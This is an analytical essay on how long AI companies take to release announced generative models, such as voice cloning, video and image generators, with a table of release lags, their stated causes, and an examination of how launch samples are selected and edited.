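Six weeks later, on 13 May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's conversational voice, which could reply quickly and naturally to speech. In June it postponed the launch to work on possible safety problems, and at the end of July it gave the feature to a small number of subscribers. On 24 September, 134 days after the demonstration, it began opening the feature to all Plus and Team subscribers (The Star, *OpenAI rolls out new voice assistant to all paid ChatGPT users*, 2024). Subscribers in the European Union, Britain, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein had to wait longer, according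 to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*.

GPT-4o's voice was at least as lifelike as Voice Engine's and much more useful in conversation. Unlike Voice Engine, it was limited to preset voices from actors, and OpenAI said the product would not be able to imitate other people.

This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI meant what it said about misuse. If the obstacle had been cost or unfinished work, both products would probably have been late. But OpenAI released lifelike speech within months and withheld only the part that lets a user impersonate someone. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity would produce the same pattern, though, and outsiders can't easily distinguish that from concern for the victims.

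OpenAI kept this split when it launched GPT-Live, the successor to this voice mode, on 8 July 2026. It began rolling GPT-Live out to ChatGPT users around the world that day. According to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the company again limited ChatGPT to predefined voices and added safeguards against imitating a real person.

### Custom Voices

OpenAI eventually began selling voice cloning, but only to some customers. In March 2025 it still offered developers only preset voices, though The Decoder reported that it planned to allow custom ones. OpenAI's developer *Changelog* lists the release of Custom Voices "for eligible customers" on 15 December 2025, 626 days after the Voice Engine announcement. Salama (2025) wrote in *Updates for developers building with voice* that access was limited "to ensure safe use of this technology".

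OpenAI's custom voices are limited access, because a company that wants one has to ask the sales team whether it qualifies, and OpenAI decides. The word "eligible" could make this sound like a public release, since Sora was also open to eligible people, but they could see for themselves whether they qualified.

OpenAI describes the procedure in its documentation for approved customers:

1. The speaker records a fixed sentence, which in English begins "I am the owner of this voice and I consent". There are versions in 16 languages, and any departure from the script makes the request fail.
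2. The customer uploads a separate sample of the voice, no longer than 60 seconds.
3. OpenAI rejects the request if the two recordings do not come from the same person.

An organization can make at most 20 voices this way.

This largely meets the first of OpenAI's two conditions from 2024. It is much better than a checkbox, because a fraudster with a clip from someone's podcast is unlikely to have a recording of them saying that exact sentence. But the sentence is public and never changes, so anyone with another cloning tool could generate it in the victim's voice, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would detect that. Vetting customers may therefore matter more than the recording. The documentation also doesn't mention a no-go list.

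OpenAI kept the restriction throughout 2026. On 10 September, when it opened GPT-Live to developers, it told those who wanted a custom voice to contact sales about eligibility (OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026)). On 16 October it released prompt-to-voice to all its developer customers. The tool creates a new voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent, without a recording. OpenAI tells customers not to ask for a voice that imitates a named person.

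Customers can now create a new voice without approval but still need approval to copy an existing one. The later edition of OpenAI's *Changelog* shows no general release of voice cloning up to its entry for 5 November 2026. The lag had reached 951 days by then and had not ended, so it is awkward to include in any average.

Microsoft now has a similar arrangement for a product separate from VALL-E 2. In August 2026 it announced that businesses could use an approved custom voice for automated phone agents if they had the explicit consent of the person who recorded it (Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center*, 2026).

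### Was withholding worth it?

One objection to withholding these models is that fraudsters had other options. ElevenLabs began offering voice cloning to the public in January 2023, five months before Meta announced Voicebox. Later that year, Coqui published XTTS, a downloadable model that could clone a voice from about six seconds of speech. A criminal needs only one working tool, so keeping a fourth or fifth off the market may protect very few people. The GZERO commentator similarly argued that OpenAI did not need a limited test of Voice Engine to discover risks that were already in the news.

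Announcing a voice model while withholding it can also help people who want to misuse the technology. Once a company has shown that 15 seconds of speech is enough to clone a voice, others know it can be done. OpenAI revealed the least, giving only a general description of its method, while Meta and Microsoft published papers detailed enough for a capable team to rebuild their systems in time. It is hard to see why Microsoft would publish that much about VALL-E 2 if it was worried about misuse, unless its researchers were following the normal practice of their field. Withholding the trained models still kept them from people who could not build their own, who are probably the majority of would-be fraudsters.

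Withholding a voice model also makes it harder to defend against misuse, because researchers need many examples of cloned speech to build a detector. Meta's few samples were not enough to check its classifier properly.

The argument for withholding is stronger than these objections suggest, but mostly for models that people can download. A company that runs voice cloning on its own computers can ask for consent, watch for abuse, close accounts and add watermarks. OpenAI began watermarking GPT-Live's audio in July 2026 and offers a public tool for checking files, though the tool can't identify a clone made with another company's model unless that company has also marked it. None of these safeguards works reliably once people have their own copies of a model. For example, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech model that could imitate a voice from a short sample, in August 2025. It disabled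 the code repository in early September after finding that people had used the model in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose, but copies that others had already made stayed in circulation.

A hosted service is safer only if the company uses its control. When Consumer Reports examined six voice cloning services in March 2025, it found that four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) had no technical check that the speaker had agreed, and its staff could clone a voice from publicly available audio. Requiring a consent recording, as OpenAI does, would have improved any of the four without closing it to the public. OpenAI still limits cloning to customers it approves, possibly because of its scale. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT by voice or dictation, and a cloning button there would reach many who would never look for a specialist site.

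Withholding voice models was also meant to give institutions time to adapt. In March 2024 OpenAI urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers, and it had been warning policymakers privately since the previous summer. Banks could act on this advice without access to Voice Engine. In July 2025, 16 months after OpenAI's public warning, Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authorization to move large sums of money.

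## How long the gaps have been, and why

Sora reached the public 298 days after OpenAI showed it, and some of the voice-cloning models have never been released. The table below compares these cases with other well-known models announced between 2022 and late 2026 to show how typical they are. It includes Google's Genie models, which generate a scene that the user can move around in.

Most of the dates come from the makers. The last column gives the reason the maker stated, which may not be the real one. Gaps that had not ended are counted up to 5 November 2026.

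| Capability | Announced | Limited access | Public release | Lag in days | Main stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (Google, images) | 23 May 2022 | Late 2022, two narrow demos | 12 Oct 2023 | 507 | Misuse, biased training data |
| Make-A-Video (Meta, video) | 29 Sept 2022 | None announced | None | Open: 1,498 | Safety testing |
| MusicLM (Google, music) | 26 Jan 2023 | Some musicians | 10 May 2023, with a waitlist | 104 | Copying of existing music |
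| Voicebox (Meta, voice cloning) | 16 June 2023 | None announced | None | Open: 1,238 | Misuse |
| Sora (OpenAI, video) | 15 Feb 2024 | 15 Feb 2024 | 9 Dec 2024 | 298 | Quality, safety, computing |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (Stability AI, images) | 22 Feb 2024 | From Feb 2024 | 17 Apr 2024 | 55 | Testing quality and safety |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, voice cloning) | 29 Mar 2024 | Late 2023 | None | Open: 951 | Impersonation |
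| GPT-4o image output (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | Not disclosed | 25 Mar 2025 | 316 | Infrastructure, usability, safety |
| Veo (Google, video) | 14 May 2024 | From May 2024 | 13 Feb 2025 | 275 | Safety testing |
| Movie Gen (Meta, video with sound) | 4 Oct 2024 | Oct 2024 | None | Open: 762 | Cost and speed |
| Genie 3 (Google, explorable scenes) | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2025 | 29 Jan 2026 | 177 | Feedback, unknown risks |
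| Sora 2 (OpenAI, video with sound) | 30 Sept 2025 | Staff only | 30 Sept 2025, by invitation | 0 | None |
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance, video with sound) | 12 Feb 2026 | Not disclosed | 12 Feb 2026, in China | 0 | Copyright, outside China |
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance, video with sound) | 23 June 2026 | By 23 June 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 38 | None given |
| Genie 4 (Google, explorable scenes with sound) | 27 Oct 2026 | 27 Oct 2026 | 18 Nov 2026 | 22 | None given |

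### Dates that needed a decision

Imagen's release date is the day Google let American adults generate images in Search. *New ways to get inspired with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2023) announced the feature without naming the model, but Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* later confirmed that it was Imagen. Google also began offering Imagen to cloud customers in 2023, no earlier than May, so the lag could be as short as 352 days if that counts as the release. Before that, Google had added two demos to its AI Test Kitchen app, one for designing cities and one for designing monsters, according to 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories* (2022). The demos were much narrower than the general text-to-image generator Google had announced, and Creative Bloq noted that they had a waiting list.

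MusicLM also had a waitlist, but people who got in could describe whatever music they liked. The lag was 104 days if the waitlisted version counts as a public release. If it doesn't, the lag lasted until Google opened MusicFX, a later music tool. MusicFX was open by 1 February 2024, when SiliconANGLE's *Google powers up Bard with Gemini Pro and releases new AI tools* (2024) reported an upgrade to it, so the lag would be at most 371 days.

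The lags for Meta's two video models, Make-A-Video and Movie Gen, are harder to measure. In September 2025 Meta opened Vibes, a feed of AI videos where people can also make their own from a prompt, but it relied at first on models from two other companies, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs. The table lists both lags as open because Meta had announced its own technology. If the only test were whether Meta's users could turn text into video, Make-A-Video's lag would be 1,092 days and Movie Gen's would be 356.

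The gap for Stable Diffusion 3 depends on which release is counted. Developers could pay to use the model 55 days after it was announced. Stability AI had built its reputation on open weights, so the download dates matter too. People could download a medium-sized version after 111 days and a large version, released as Stable Diffusion 3.5, after 243 days.

### The median, with and without open lags

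Eleven of the fifteen lags have ended. They lasted 0, 0, 22, 38, 55, 104, 177, 275, 298, 316 and 507 days, with a median of 104.

That figure is too low because it leaves out the four models that have not been released. Each of their lags has already passed 507 days, so they will rank above every finished lag whenever they end. The median of all fifteen lags is 275 days.

An average is less useful here because it depends on whether unreleased models are counted. For released models, the gap averages 163 days. Including the unreleased models' waits so far raises the average to 416 days, and that figure will keep rising until Meta and OpenAI release those models, which they may never do.

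The median of all fifteen lags also depends less on the decisions above. Counting Vibes as the end of Meta's lags raises the median of the finished lags from 104 to 177 days, but the median of all fifteen stays at 275. Counting MusicFX as MusicLM's release also raises the median of the finished lags to 177 days, and raises the median of all fifteen to 298.

Ranking the open lags at the top works only because they are so long. If a company had announced a model last month and not released it, nobody could yet tell whether its lag would end up above or below the median. Standard statistical methods can handle such cases (the most common, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts each open case only for as long as someone has observed it), but fifteen hand-picked cases hardly justify them.

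### Computing

The changes a company made to a model between announcing and releasing it are often better evidence of why the gap occurred than the company's own explanation. The main change to Sora was that it became faster and made shorter clips.

Movie Gen is the clearest case after Sora. The day Meta announced it, chief product officer Chris Cox wrote that the company would not release it as a product soon because it was too expensive and too slow. In June 2025 Meta released a video editing tool that it said Movie Gen had inspired. The tool offered about 50 preset effects on clips of up to ten seconds, which is much cheaper to run than letting everyone generate new video with sound from any prompt.

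The reason for the delay is less clear for GPT-4o's image output. OpenAI showed examples in May 2024, including a movie poster and a handwritten poem. It said it still had to work on infrastructure, usability and safety, but not which would take longest. ChatGPT could already make pictures with an older model, DALL-E 3, so OpenAI was probably in less of a hurry to release the new one.

When the feature came out in March 2025, Altman said OpenAI's chips were "melting". OpenAI temporarily limited how many images people could make, and free users waited about another week for access. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week or so. Computing power was therefore scarce at release, though this doesn't prove that a shortage caused the ten-month wait. A shortage still seems a more likely cause than safety concerns,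 because OpenAI loosened its rules at the same time and let users make pictures of many public figures, which it had previously refused.

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced a preview of the model for "a small cohort of academics and creators" so that Google could collect feedback and learn about the risks. Google didn't give cost as a reason for holding the model back, but it must be expensive to serve. It generates 24 frames a second while the user moves around, and for each frame it has to take account of everything generated so far, so that a tree is still there when the user turns back. A company also can't queue this work until chips are free, as it can with an ordinary video, because the user is moving through the scene as the model generates it.

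The product Google released fits this explanation. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) limited each scene to 60 seconds, although Google had claimed in the announcement that scenes stayed largely consistent for several minutes. It also left out the ability to change a scene with new text while exploring it. Access required Google's most expensive consumer plan, AI Ultra, which cost $250 a month according to Engadget's *Google's Project Genie lets you create your own 3D interactive worlds*.

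### Misuse and bias

Imagen was the best image generator by Google's own tests when Google announced it. It scored 7.27 on FID, where lower is better, against 10.39 for OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Google Research's *Imagen* nevertheless gave several reasons for withholding it. People might misuse it. Google had trained it partly on LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web that contained pornography and racist slurs. The model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. Human raters also liked its pictures less when they included people.

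Google said it would not release Imagen without further safeguards, and it later added some. Image generation in Search blocked harmful or misleading content and put a watermark and an identifying label in every image. At first it worked only in English, for American adults who had signed up for Google's experiments. So the changes match Google's stated reasons for waiting better than they do in the case of Genie 3.

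The worry about generating pictures of people turned out to be justified. On 1 February 2024 Google added image generation with Imagen 2 to its chatbot Bard, soon renamed Gemini, and advertised more realistic hands and faces. Three weeks later it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people because the chatbot had been drawing historical figures, including German soldiers from the Second World War, as racially diverse. Google had overcorrected for the bias that its researchers had found in 2022. It began restoring the feature about six months later.

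Withholding Imagen did little to keep realistic image generation from the public. In August 2022, three months after Google announced Imagen, Stability AI released the original Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. Like Imagen, it was trained on LAION data. Google did avoid blame for what people would have made with Imagen, which may have mattered more to a company of its size than to a start-up.

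### Copyright

Copyright concerns delayed the release of MusicLM, Google's music model. In their 2023 paper, Agostinelli and colleagues tested whether it reproduced its training music. Exact copies were very rare, but about 1% of the outputs they tested approximately matched music in the training data. They wrote that they had no plans to release the model. Google released it less than four months later, as a tool that refused requests that named particular artists or asked for singing.

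Seedance 2.0 was released first and restricted afterward. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched it in China on 12 February 2026. Users' clips spread quickly on Chinese social media, and TechNode mentions one showing Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt.

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the Hollywood studios, protested the same day. It accused ByteDance of using copyrighted work on a large scale. A day later the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the model, and a Japanese minister, Kimi Onoda, said the government would investigate. Disney, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Netflix sent letters telling ByteDance to stop the model from generating their characters. Disney also accused ByteDance of having trained Seedance on those characters without permission. (Most of these details come from a summary attached to Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance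 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026), which Caixin labels as AI-generated, so the exact days may be off.)

ByteDance reacted quickly in China, where an executive at Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, said on 15 February that Seedance would temporarily stop generating realistic faces and protected characters. The model stayed available there, and ByteDance published prices for business customers in early March. ByteDance suspended the release outside China. Caixin confirmed the suspension on 16 March with people close to the company, which had not commented.

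The suspension ended soon after that, on 26 March, when ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in Africa, South America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia through its video editing app CapCut. These regions did not include the United States or Japan, where the complaints had come from. According to CnTechPost's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes overseas after Hollywood copyright clash*, users could not upload images or videos containing real faces, and every clip carried a visible watermark and hidden data marking it as AI-made.

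By August the Motion Picture Association was saying that ByteDance had listened to its feedback and added new guardrails, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). This probably settles only part of the dispute. Disney also objected to the model being trained on its films, and a filter that stops the model from producing Mickey Mouse can't undo that training.

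It is unusually clear that the threats caused the suspension, because they were public and the restrictions followed soon after. Computing doesn't explain it, since ByteDance kept selling clips in China throughout, at a business price of about 14 yuan ($2) for 15 seconds.

Seedance 2.0 has a release lag of zero under the definition because Chinese users could try it on the first day. Users in the CapCut regions waited 42 days and Americans waited longer, so the zero is a poor summary of the case.

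### Two short waits at ByteDance

ByteDance announced the next version, Seedance 2.5, at a conference on 23 June 2026. DoNews reported in *视频生成大模型 Seedance 2.5 将于 7 月初发布* (2026) that companies around the world were already testing it and that ByteDance expected to launch it in early July. On 9 July, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 quoted insiders in *Seedance 2.5将于7月16开放API* (2026) who said developers would get API access on 16 July. Customers who had committed to spending 90 million yuan would supposedly get it 48 hours earlier.

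Both dates slipped. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) announced the launch in two Chinese apps on 31 July, and developers got access on 7 August. ByteDance gave no reason for the delays, which could have come from unfinished work, a shortage of chips or something else. It raised its price for generating video without video input from 46 to 70 yuan per million tokens, according to 凤凰网's *消息称Seedance 2.5将于今日下午两点开放API公测* (2026), which suggests that the new model costs more to run.

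ByteDance released a 4K version of Seedance 2.5, with four times as many pixels as 1080p, in two stages. It gave the model to 20 film studios and directors on 22 October and to developers generally 25 days later, on 16 November. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) reports that about 20 productions were trying it, one of which might be on television as early as November.

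The 4K testers had less than a month of limited access, compared with nine months for Sora's artists. ByteDance had less to find out, because the public had been using the same model at lower resolution since July. The trial also worked as advertising. DoNews' *进剧组、入片场、登银幕*, an enthusiastic article published the day after the release, quotes several testers praising the model's close-ups and lighting and none criticizing it. As with Sora, the public heard mostly about the testers' successes.

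(The table leaves out the 4K version because it is an upgrade to a model already listed. Including it would lower the median from 104 to about 80 days for finished lags and from 275 to 226 for all of them.)

### Regional rules and competition

Regional rules almost never affect release lags as defined here, because release in one country is enough to end the lag. They affect how long people elsewhere wait after that. Europeans waited another 81 days for Sora and got GPT-4o's voice later than Americans. Companies seldom say which rule is responsible, and a regional limit can have other causes. Google first opened Genie 3 only in the United States and later extended it to adult Ultra subscribers worldwide, according to Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration*. The initial limit may have been for legal reasons, but opening in one country is also an easy way to limit demand.

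Competition can shorten the wait. On 12 March 2025, Google let developers use image output built into its Gemini 2.0 Flash model, much like the feature OpenAI had been holding back since the previous May. OpenAI released its version 13 days later, which is too little time to build such a feature but enough to speed up the release of a nearly finished one.

Other cases suggest that competition doesn't always shorten the gap. Google kept Imagen from the public for more than a year after Stable Diffusion came out. When it announced Genie 2 in December 2024, Willison (2024) observed that there was nothing to play with, while people could already play Oasis, a rival imitation of Minecraft from two much smaller companies. Google didn't open a Genie model to the public until nearly 14 months after the announcement.

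Hurrying also has drawbacks. Stable Diffusion 3 had the shortest nonzero lag of any 2024 model in the table, but users of its downloadable version posted pictures of badly deformed people lying on grass. Stability AI admitted within a month that the model had not met expectations.

### Why announce early

A company could avoid the gap by waiting to announce a model until it is ready. Companies often announce earlier, which suggests that they get some value from doing so.

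OpenAI said it announced Sora and Voice Engine without releasing them in order to warn society. This reason is more convincing for Voice Engine, because OpenAI gave concrete advice, such as telling banks to stop relying on voices to identify customers. For Sora, it only said that people should know what was coming. A warning also works better if it describes the model's typical output, but launch pages usually show better results than the model typically produces.

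Research credit is a less noble reason but probably a more important one at Google and Meta. Scientists get credit for being first, and a rival may publish within days, as when Google announced Imagen Video less than a week after Meta announced Make-A-Video. Like an academic paper, the Genie 3 page names 23 key contributors, thanks dozens of others, and gives a reference for citing it.

Credit matters for recruitment too, because the best researchers can choose between several employers and may not want to spend years on something they can't talk about. Tim Brooks, who had co-led Sora at OpenAI, is one of the people thanked on the Genie 3 page. But no company in the table says it announced a model to attract staff, so this explanation rests mostly on common sense.

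Companies seem to time some announcements around their rivals' launches. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual conference, where Google announced Veo. Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion 3 a week after OpenAI announced Sora. Companies announce so much that some coincidences are inevitable, but probably not all of these were accidental.

Economists have studied the same behavior in other industries. In a 1986 paper, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modeled a market in which a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. An early announcement persuades some customers to wait instead of buying the existing product, which can make the new one win even when society would have been better off without the switch. David Dranove and Neil Gandal (2003) found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival to the DVD, temporarily slowed DVD sales.

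This effect is probably weak for people who make videos. They can subscribe to Runway this month and Sora the next, so they lose little by not waiting. It might be stronger for a studio choosing which system to build its production around.

Jehoshua Eliashberg and Thomas Robertson surveyed managers in 1988 and found that companies with a small market share were more likely to announce products early. A market leader has more to lose, because customers may stop buying its current product while they wait for the next one. OpenAI had no video product in February 2024, so showing Sora cost it no sales. It had a video product by the time it announced Sora 2. Seedance 2.5 is a counterexample, since ByteDance announced it more than five weeks before release while selling Seedance 2.0.

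### Whether the gaps have shrunk

The gaps in this table have clearly shortened. For the ten capabilities announced from 2022 to 2024, the median gap is between 316 and 507 days, including gaps that have not yet ended. For the five announced since then, it is 22 days.

This difference is partly an artifact of timing, because a model announced in October 2026 has a known lag only if it was released very soon afterward. Genie 4 is in the table partly because Google released it so soon. A fairer comparison gives every model the same 100 days after its announcement. In that time, the public could use one of the ten older models (Stable Diffusion 3) and three of the four newer ones that were announced at least 100 days ago. The difference between the two groups is still large, but it rests on only four recent models.

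The choice of models matters even more. Delays make news, so long ones are probably overrepresented among the well-known cases from 2022 to 2024. The older group also includes all four Meta and OpenAI models with open lags, and the newer group has no voice-cloning model and nothing from Meta.

Comparing successive models from the same company avoids some of these problems:

- **Explorable scenes at Google.** The public waited 421 days after Genie 2 was announced before it could use any Genie model. Genie 3 took 177 days and Genie 4 took 22.
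- **Video at Google.** Veo took 275 days, Veo 2 took 59, and American Ultra subscribers could use Veo 3 on the day of its announcement in May 2025.
- **Video at OpenAI.** The lag fell from 298 days for Sora to between zero and six for Sora 2.
- **Video at ByteDance.** The lag rose from zero to 38 days.

The lags fell in three of the four, and the lag for OpenAI's conversational voice also fell, from 134 days with GPT-4o to zero with GPT-Live. The simplest explanation is that the second model is easier to release because the company already has an app, filters, watermarks and some idea of how many people will use it. If so, the gaps have shrunk for improved versions of existing products, and there is little reason to expect shorter gaps for the next new kind of capability. Genie 3, the only recent model in the table that opened a new kind of product to the public, had by far the longest lag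 of the five.

Genie 4 also shows that a short lag can leave out who gets access and when. gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026) dates the announcement to 27 October. The next day, Gangwar's *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (2026) reported that only trusted testers had it and that Ultra subscribers would get it "in the coming weeks". Google opened it to eligible Ultra subscribers on 18 November, according to Rivas and Kumar's *Genie 4 is now available* (2026). Developers could use it by the next day, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Opens Genie 4 World Model to Developers via Gemini API* (2026).

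Google released Genie 4 22 days after announcing it, but *Genie 4 is now available* (gen-ai.news, 2026) notes that the app was still limited to Google's top plan. Earlier releases were open to more people. Google offered Imagen free to American adults in 2023, and OpenAI made Sora available to anyone with a $20 subscription in 2024. Google announced Genie 3 in August 2025, and when Genie 4 was released 470 days later, customers on cheaper plans still had neither model.

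## How launch samples are chosen and edited

A generative model gives a different result each time, so a company preparing a launch can run one prompt repeatedly and publish only the best result. It can also edit that result before publishing it.

### What picking the best does

Suppose a prompt gives a good clip with probability *p*. The chance that all of *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one good clip is

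1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model has a 10% chance of producing a good clip from a prompt, the chance of getting at least one good clip is 41% in five independent attempts and over 99% in 50. Its developer can therefore fill a launch page with good clips by trying each prompt many times, while a user who tries one of the same prompts once will probably get a bad clip.

Developers can afford the extra attempts even when a model is expensive to run. A page of 50 good clips takes about 500 attempts if one in ten succeeds, and about 5,000 if one in a hundred does. OpenAI let Sora's early testers make far more requests than that.

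A second formula covers comparisons. Take two equally good models, and compare the best of *m* samples from the first with the best of *n* samples from the second. The first model wins with probability

*m* / (*m* + *n*),

because each of the *m* + *n* samples is equally likely to be the best of them all, and *m* of them come from the first model. The best of 5 beats the best of 100 in 5 cases out of 105, or just under 5%. The formula also applies to a user with the very model that made the launch clip. If that clip was the best of 50, a single attempt by the user will beat it one time in 51.

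Selected clips can show users what to expect if the developer says how many attempts each one took. A film editor willing to make 50 attempts at every shot, for example, can expect results about as good as a launch clip chosen from 50 attempts. But OpenAI did not say how many attempts it made for each Sora clip, so neither film editors nor casual users could tell what results they would get.

### Where the formulas go wrong

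Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent. The second also assumes that everyone ranks clips on a single scale of quality, with no ties.

Picking the best sample exaggerates a model's ability most on prompts that it usually fails. On easier prompts, generating more samples often makes little difference. If a prompt works half the time, the best of 5 samples is good in 97% of cases and the best of 100 practically always. A viewer who cares only whether the clip follows the prompt would call nearly all comparisons between the two a tie.

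People also disagree about quality. If the person choosing the clips likes smooth motion but the viewer cares about realistic faces, the choice is partly random by the viewer's standards, so picking the best of five helps less than the formula implies.

Independence is harder to check, but Kang and Zwicker (2026) provide a test in *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*. They gave Mochi, an open video model, prompts written to make it fail. Some asked for an event late in the clip, such as a wave flattening a sandcastle, and others asked for something to be absent, such as a highway with no vehicles. An AI judge decided whether each clip followed its prompt.

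Across three seeds, the late-event prompts succeeded 52% of the time, but a new attempt after a failure succeeded only 28% of the time. The two rates would have been about the same if the prompts had all been equally hard. For the prompts that excluded something, the rates were 63% and 25%.

The likely reason is that some prompts are much harder for the model than others, so a failure is a sign of a hard prompt. With the average success rate, the formula gives a 77% chance that at least one of two attempts at a late-event prompt will succeed. The measured rates imply 66%. (The difference may be smaller for ordinary prompts, which nobody designed to cause trouble.)

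A company can replace a hard prompt on its launch page with another, but a user usually has one particular video in mind. Choosing among prompts may therefore exaggerate a model's abilities even more than choosing among attempts at the same prompt.

Kang and Zwicker also found that a failed clip tends to be a good clip of a simpler prompt. When asked for the sandcastle and the wave, Mochi typically made a good-looking video of a sandcastle that stayed standing. That video would work well as a launch clip if it were captioned "a sandcastle on a beach". There is no evidence that any company has relabeled clips this way, but outsiders could not detect it.

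### Meta's comparison with Sora

When Meta evaluated its video model Movie Gen against rivals in October 2024, it had to deal with not knowing how sample clips had been chosen. *Movie Gen* (2024) used 1,003 prompts to compare the model with Runway's Gen-3, Luma Labs' model and Kling 1.5. Meta could run those three rivals, so it used unselected clips from them and from Movie Gen.

Meta couldn't run Sora, so it compared its own model's videos with the 158 Sora clips on OpenAI's website. It assumed these were OpenAI's best after "some unknown amount of cherry picking", so it ran each of OpenAI's prompts five times with different seeds and picked the best result by hand. It also matched the resolution and length of each pair of clips. Human raters then compared the pairs and could declare a tie.

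The paper reports net win rates, the percentage of comparisons that Movie Gen won minus the percentage it lost. The last column below shows how much the result typically changed when raters repeated the same kind of comparison.

| What raters judged | Movie Gen's net win rate over Sora | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 8.23 | 5.07 |
| Consistency between frames | 8.22 | 4.08 |
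| Naturalness of motion | 4.43 | 3.98 |
| Amount of motion | 8.86 | 1.68 |
| Following the prompt | 17.72 | 3.74 |
| Realism | 11.62 | 2.52 |
| Visual appeal | 6.45 | 4.84 |

(The paper's appendix gives the two motion figures in the last column the other way round. If the appendix is right, the lead in naturalness is more solid than it looks here.)

The introduction to *Movie Gen* says that the model outperforms Sora on overall quality, but the results section calls the win moderate. The model had 13 more wins than losses in 158 comparisons. The standard deviation accounts for disagreement among raters, but not for chance in the choice of prompts and seeds. With 158 clips, that chance alone could easily move the result by about eight percentage points in either direction, so the overall lead could be due to chance.

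The bigger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how heavily it selected. Ignoring ties, a net win rate of 8.23 means that Movie Gen won 54% of the time. The formula for comparing the best of *m* with the best of *n* then gives very different conclusions depending on OpenAI's *n*:

| If each Sora clip was the best of | The result implies that |
|---|---|
| 1 | One Sora sample was as good as the best of about 4 from Movie Gen |
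| 4 | The two models were about equal |
| 20 | One Movie Gen sample was as good as the best of about 5 from Sora |
| 100 | One Movie Gen sample was as good as the best of about 24 from Sora |

OpenAI probably made more than four attempts at many of its Sora clips, since it had months to prepare and a lot to gain. It also chose prompts that suited the model. Both suggest that the comparison was unfair to Movie Gen.

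Other things favored Movie Gen. Meta used 500 noise-removing steps for each clip in this test, whereas the paper recommends a 50-step schedule in practice. Movie Gen also had nearly eight more months of development than the model that made the clips it was compared with. Its biggest lead was in following the prompt, which OpenAI may have cared about less than beauty when it chose its clips. One of Sora's published clips was supposed to show a toy robot walking through Antarctica, but the robot was not walking.

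The safest conclusion is that by October 2024 Meta needed no more than five attempts at each prompt to roughly match the videos OpenAI had published in February. This is useful evidence of how fast the field was moving, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a user would have been happier with Movie Gen or Sora.

Movie Gen's comparison with Kling is easier to interpret because neither side hand-picked its clips. Movie Gen led by 3.87 points in overall quality, which is well within the noise, so the two models were about equal, but only Kling was on sale.

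### Altman's live prompts

People suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking from the day it announced Sora. Sam Altman responded by asking people on social media for prompts, urging them not to "hold back on the detail or difficulty", and the same day he posted videos that Sora had made from some of them (Hetzner, 2024, *AI just took another huge step*).

The clips OpenAI made from prompts it had only just received were a better demonstration than the launch page in one respect, because OpenAI could not have spent weeks on them. Hetzner mentions the suspicion that the launch clips were the best of millions. At Sora's reported speed, OpenAI could not have made millions of attempts in an afternoon, though it could have run dozens at once.

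However, Altman chose which requests to answer. If 200 people sent prompts and Sora could handle one in ten, he would still have had 20 good clips to post. OpenAI also didn't publish the attempts it rejected or say how many there were. The exercise showed that Sora could handle some prompts from strangers, but not what share of them.

Altman could have fixed most of this by promising in advance to post the first result for each of the first 20 requests. Bloomberg's private test was closer to that, but it produced only two clips.

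### "Air Head"

Artists with early access to Sora made some of its most convincing advertising. The best-known example is "Air Head", a short film by the Toronto production company Shy Kids about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Futurism (2024) points out that OpenAI presented the film without mentioning that it had needed editing.

Patrick Cederberg, who handled post-production, described the process in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (April 2024). The team typed a prompt, ChatGPT expanded it, and Sora took 10 to 20 minutes to make a clip. Clips of 3 to 20 seconds all took about the same time to make, so the team usually asked for 20 seconds and hoped that part of it would be usable.

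Sora accepted only text at that stage, so the team couldn't show it what Sonny had looked like in the previous shot. They described his clothes and the balloon in great detail each time, but the balloon still came out in the wrong color or with a face on it. Cederberg compared trying to control the timing of events to playing a slot machine. A request for a camera pan worked about six times in ten.

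The team then corrected a good deal by hand:

- They removed faces from the balloon, and a string that Sora kept hanging down the front of Sonny's shirt.
- They recolored the balloon where necessary. In a scene where Sonny chases it through a park, Futurism adds, the balloon was originally red and Sonny also had a head like a mannequin's.
- Many clips looked as if someone had filmed them in slow motion, at 50% to 75% of normal speed, so the team sped them up.
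- Sora would not pan up from Sonny's jeans to the balloon. The team generated a tall picture and moved the frame up it instead.
- They made the clips at low resolution to save time and enlarged them with other AI software. They also steadied and color-graded the footage and added film grain.

The voice is Cederberg's own, and the music is an old Shy Kids song.

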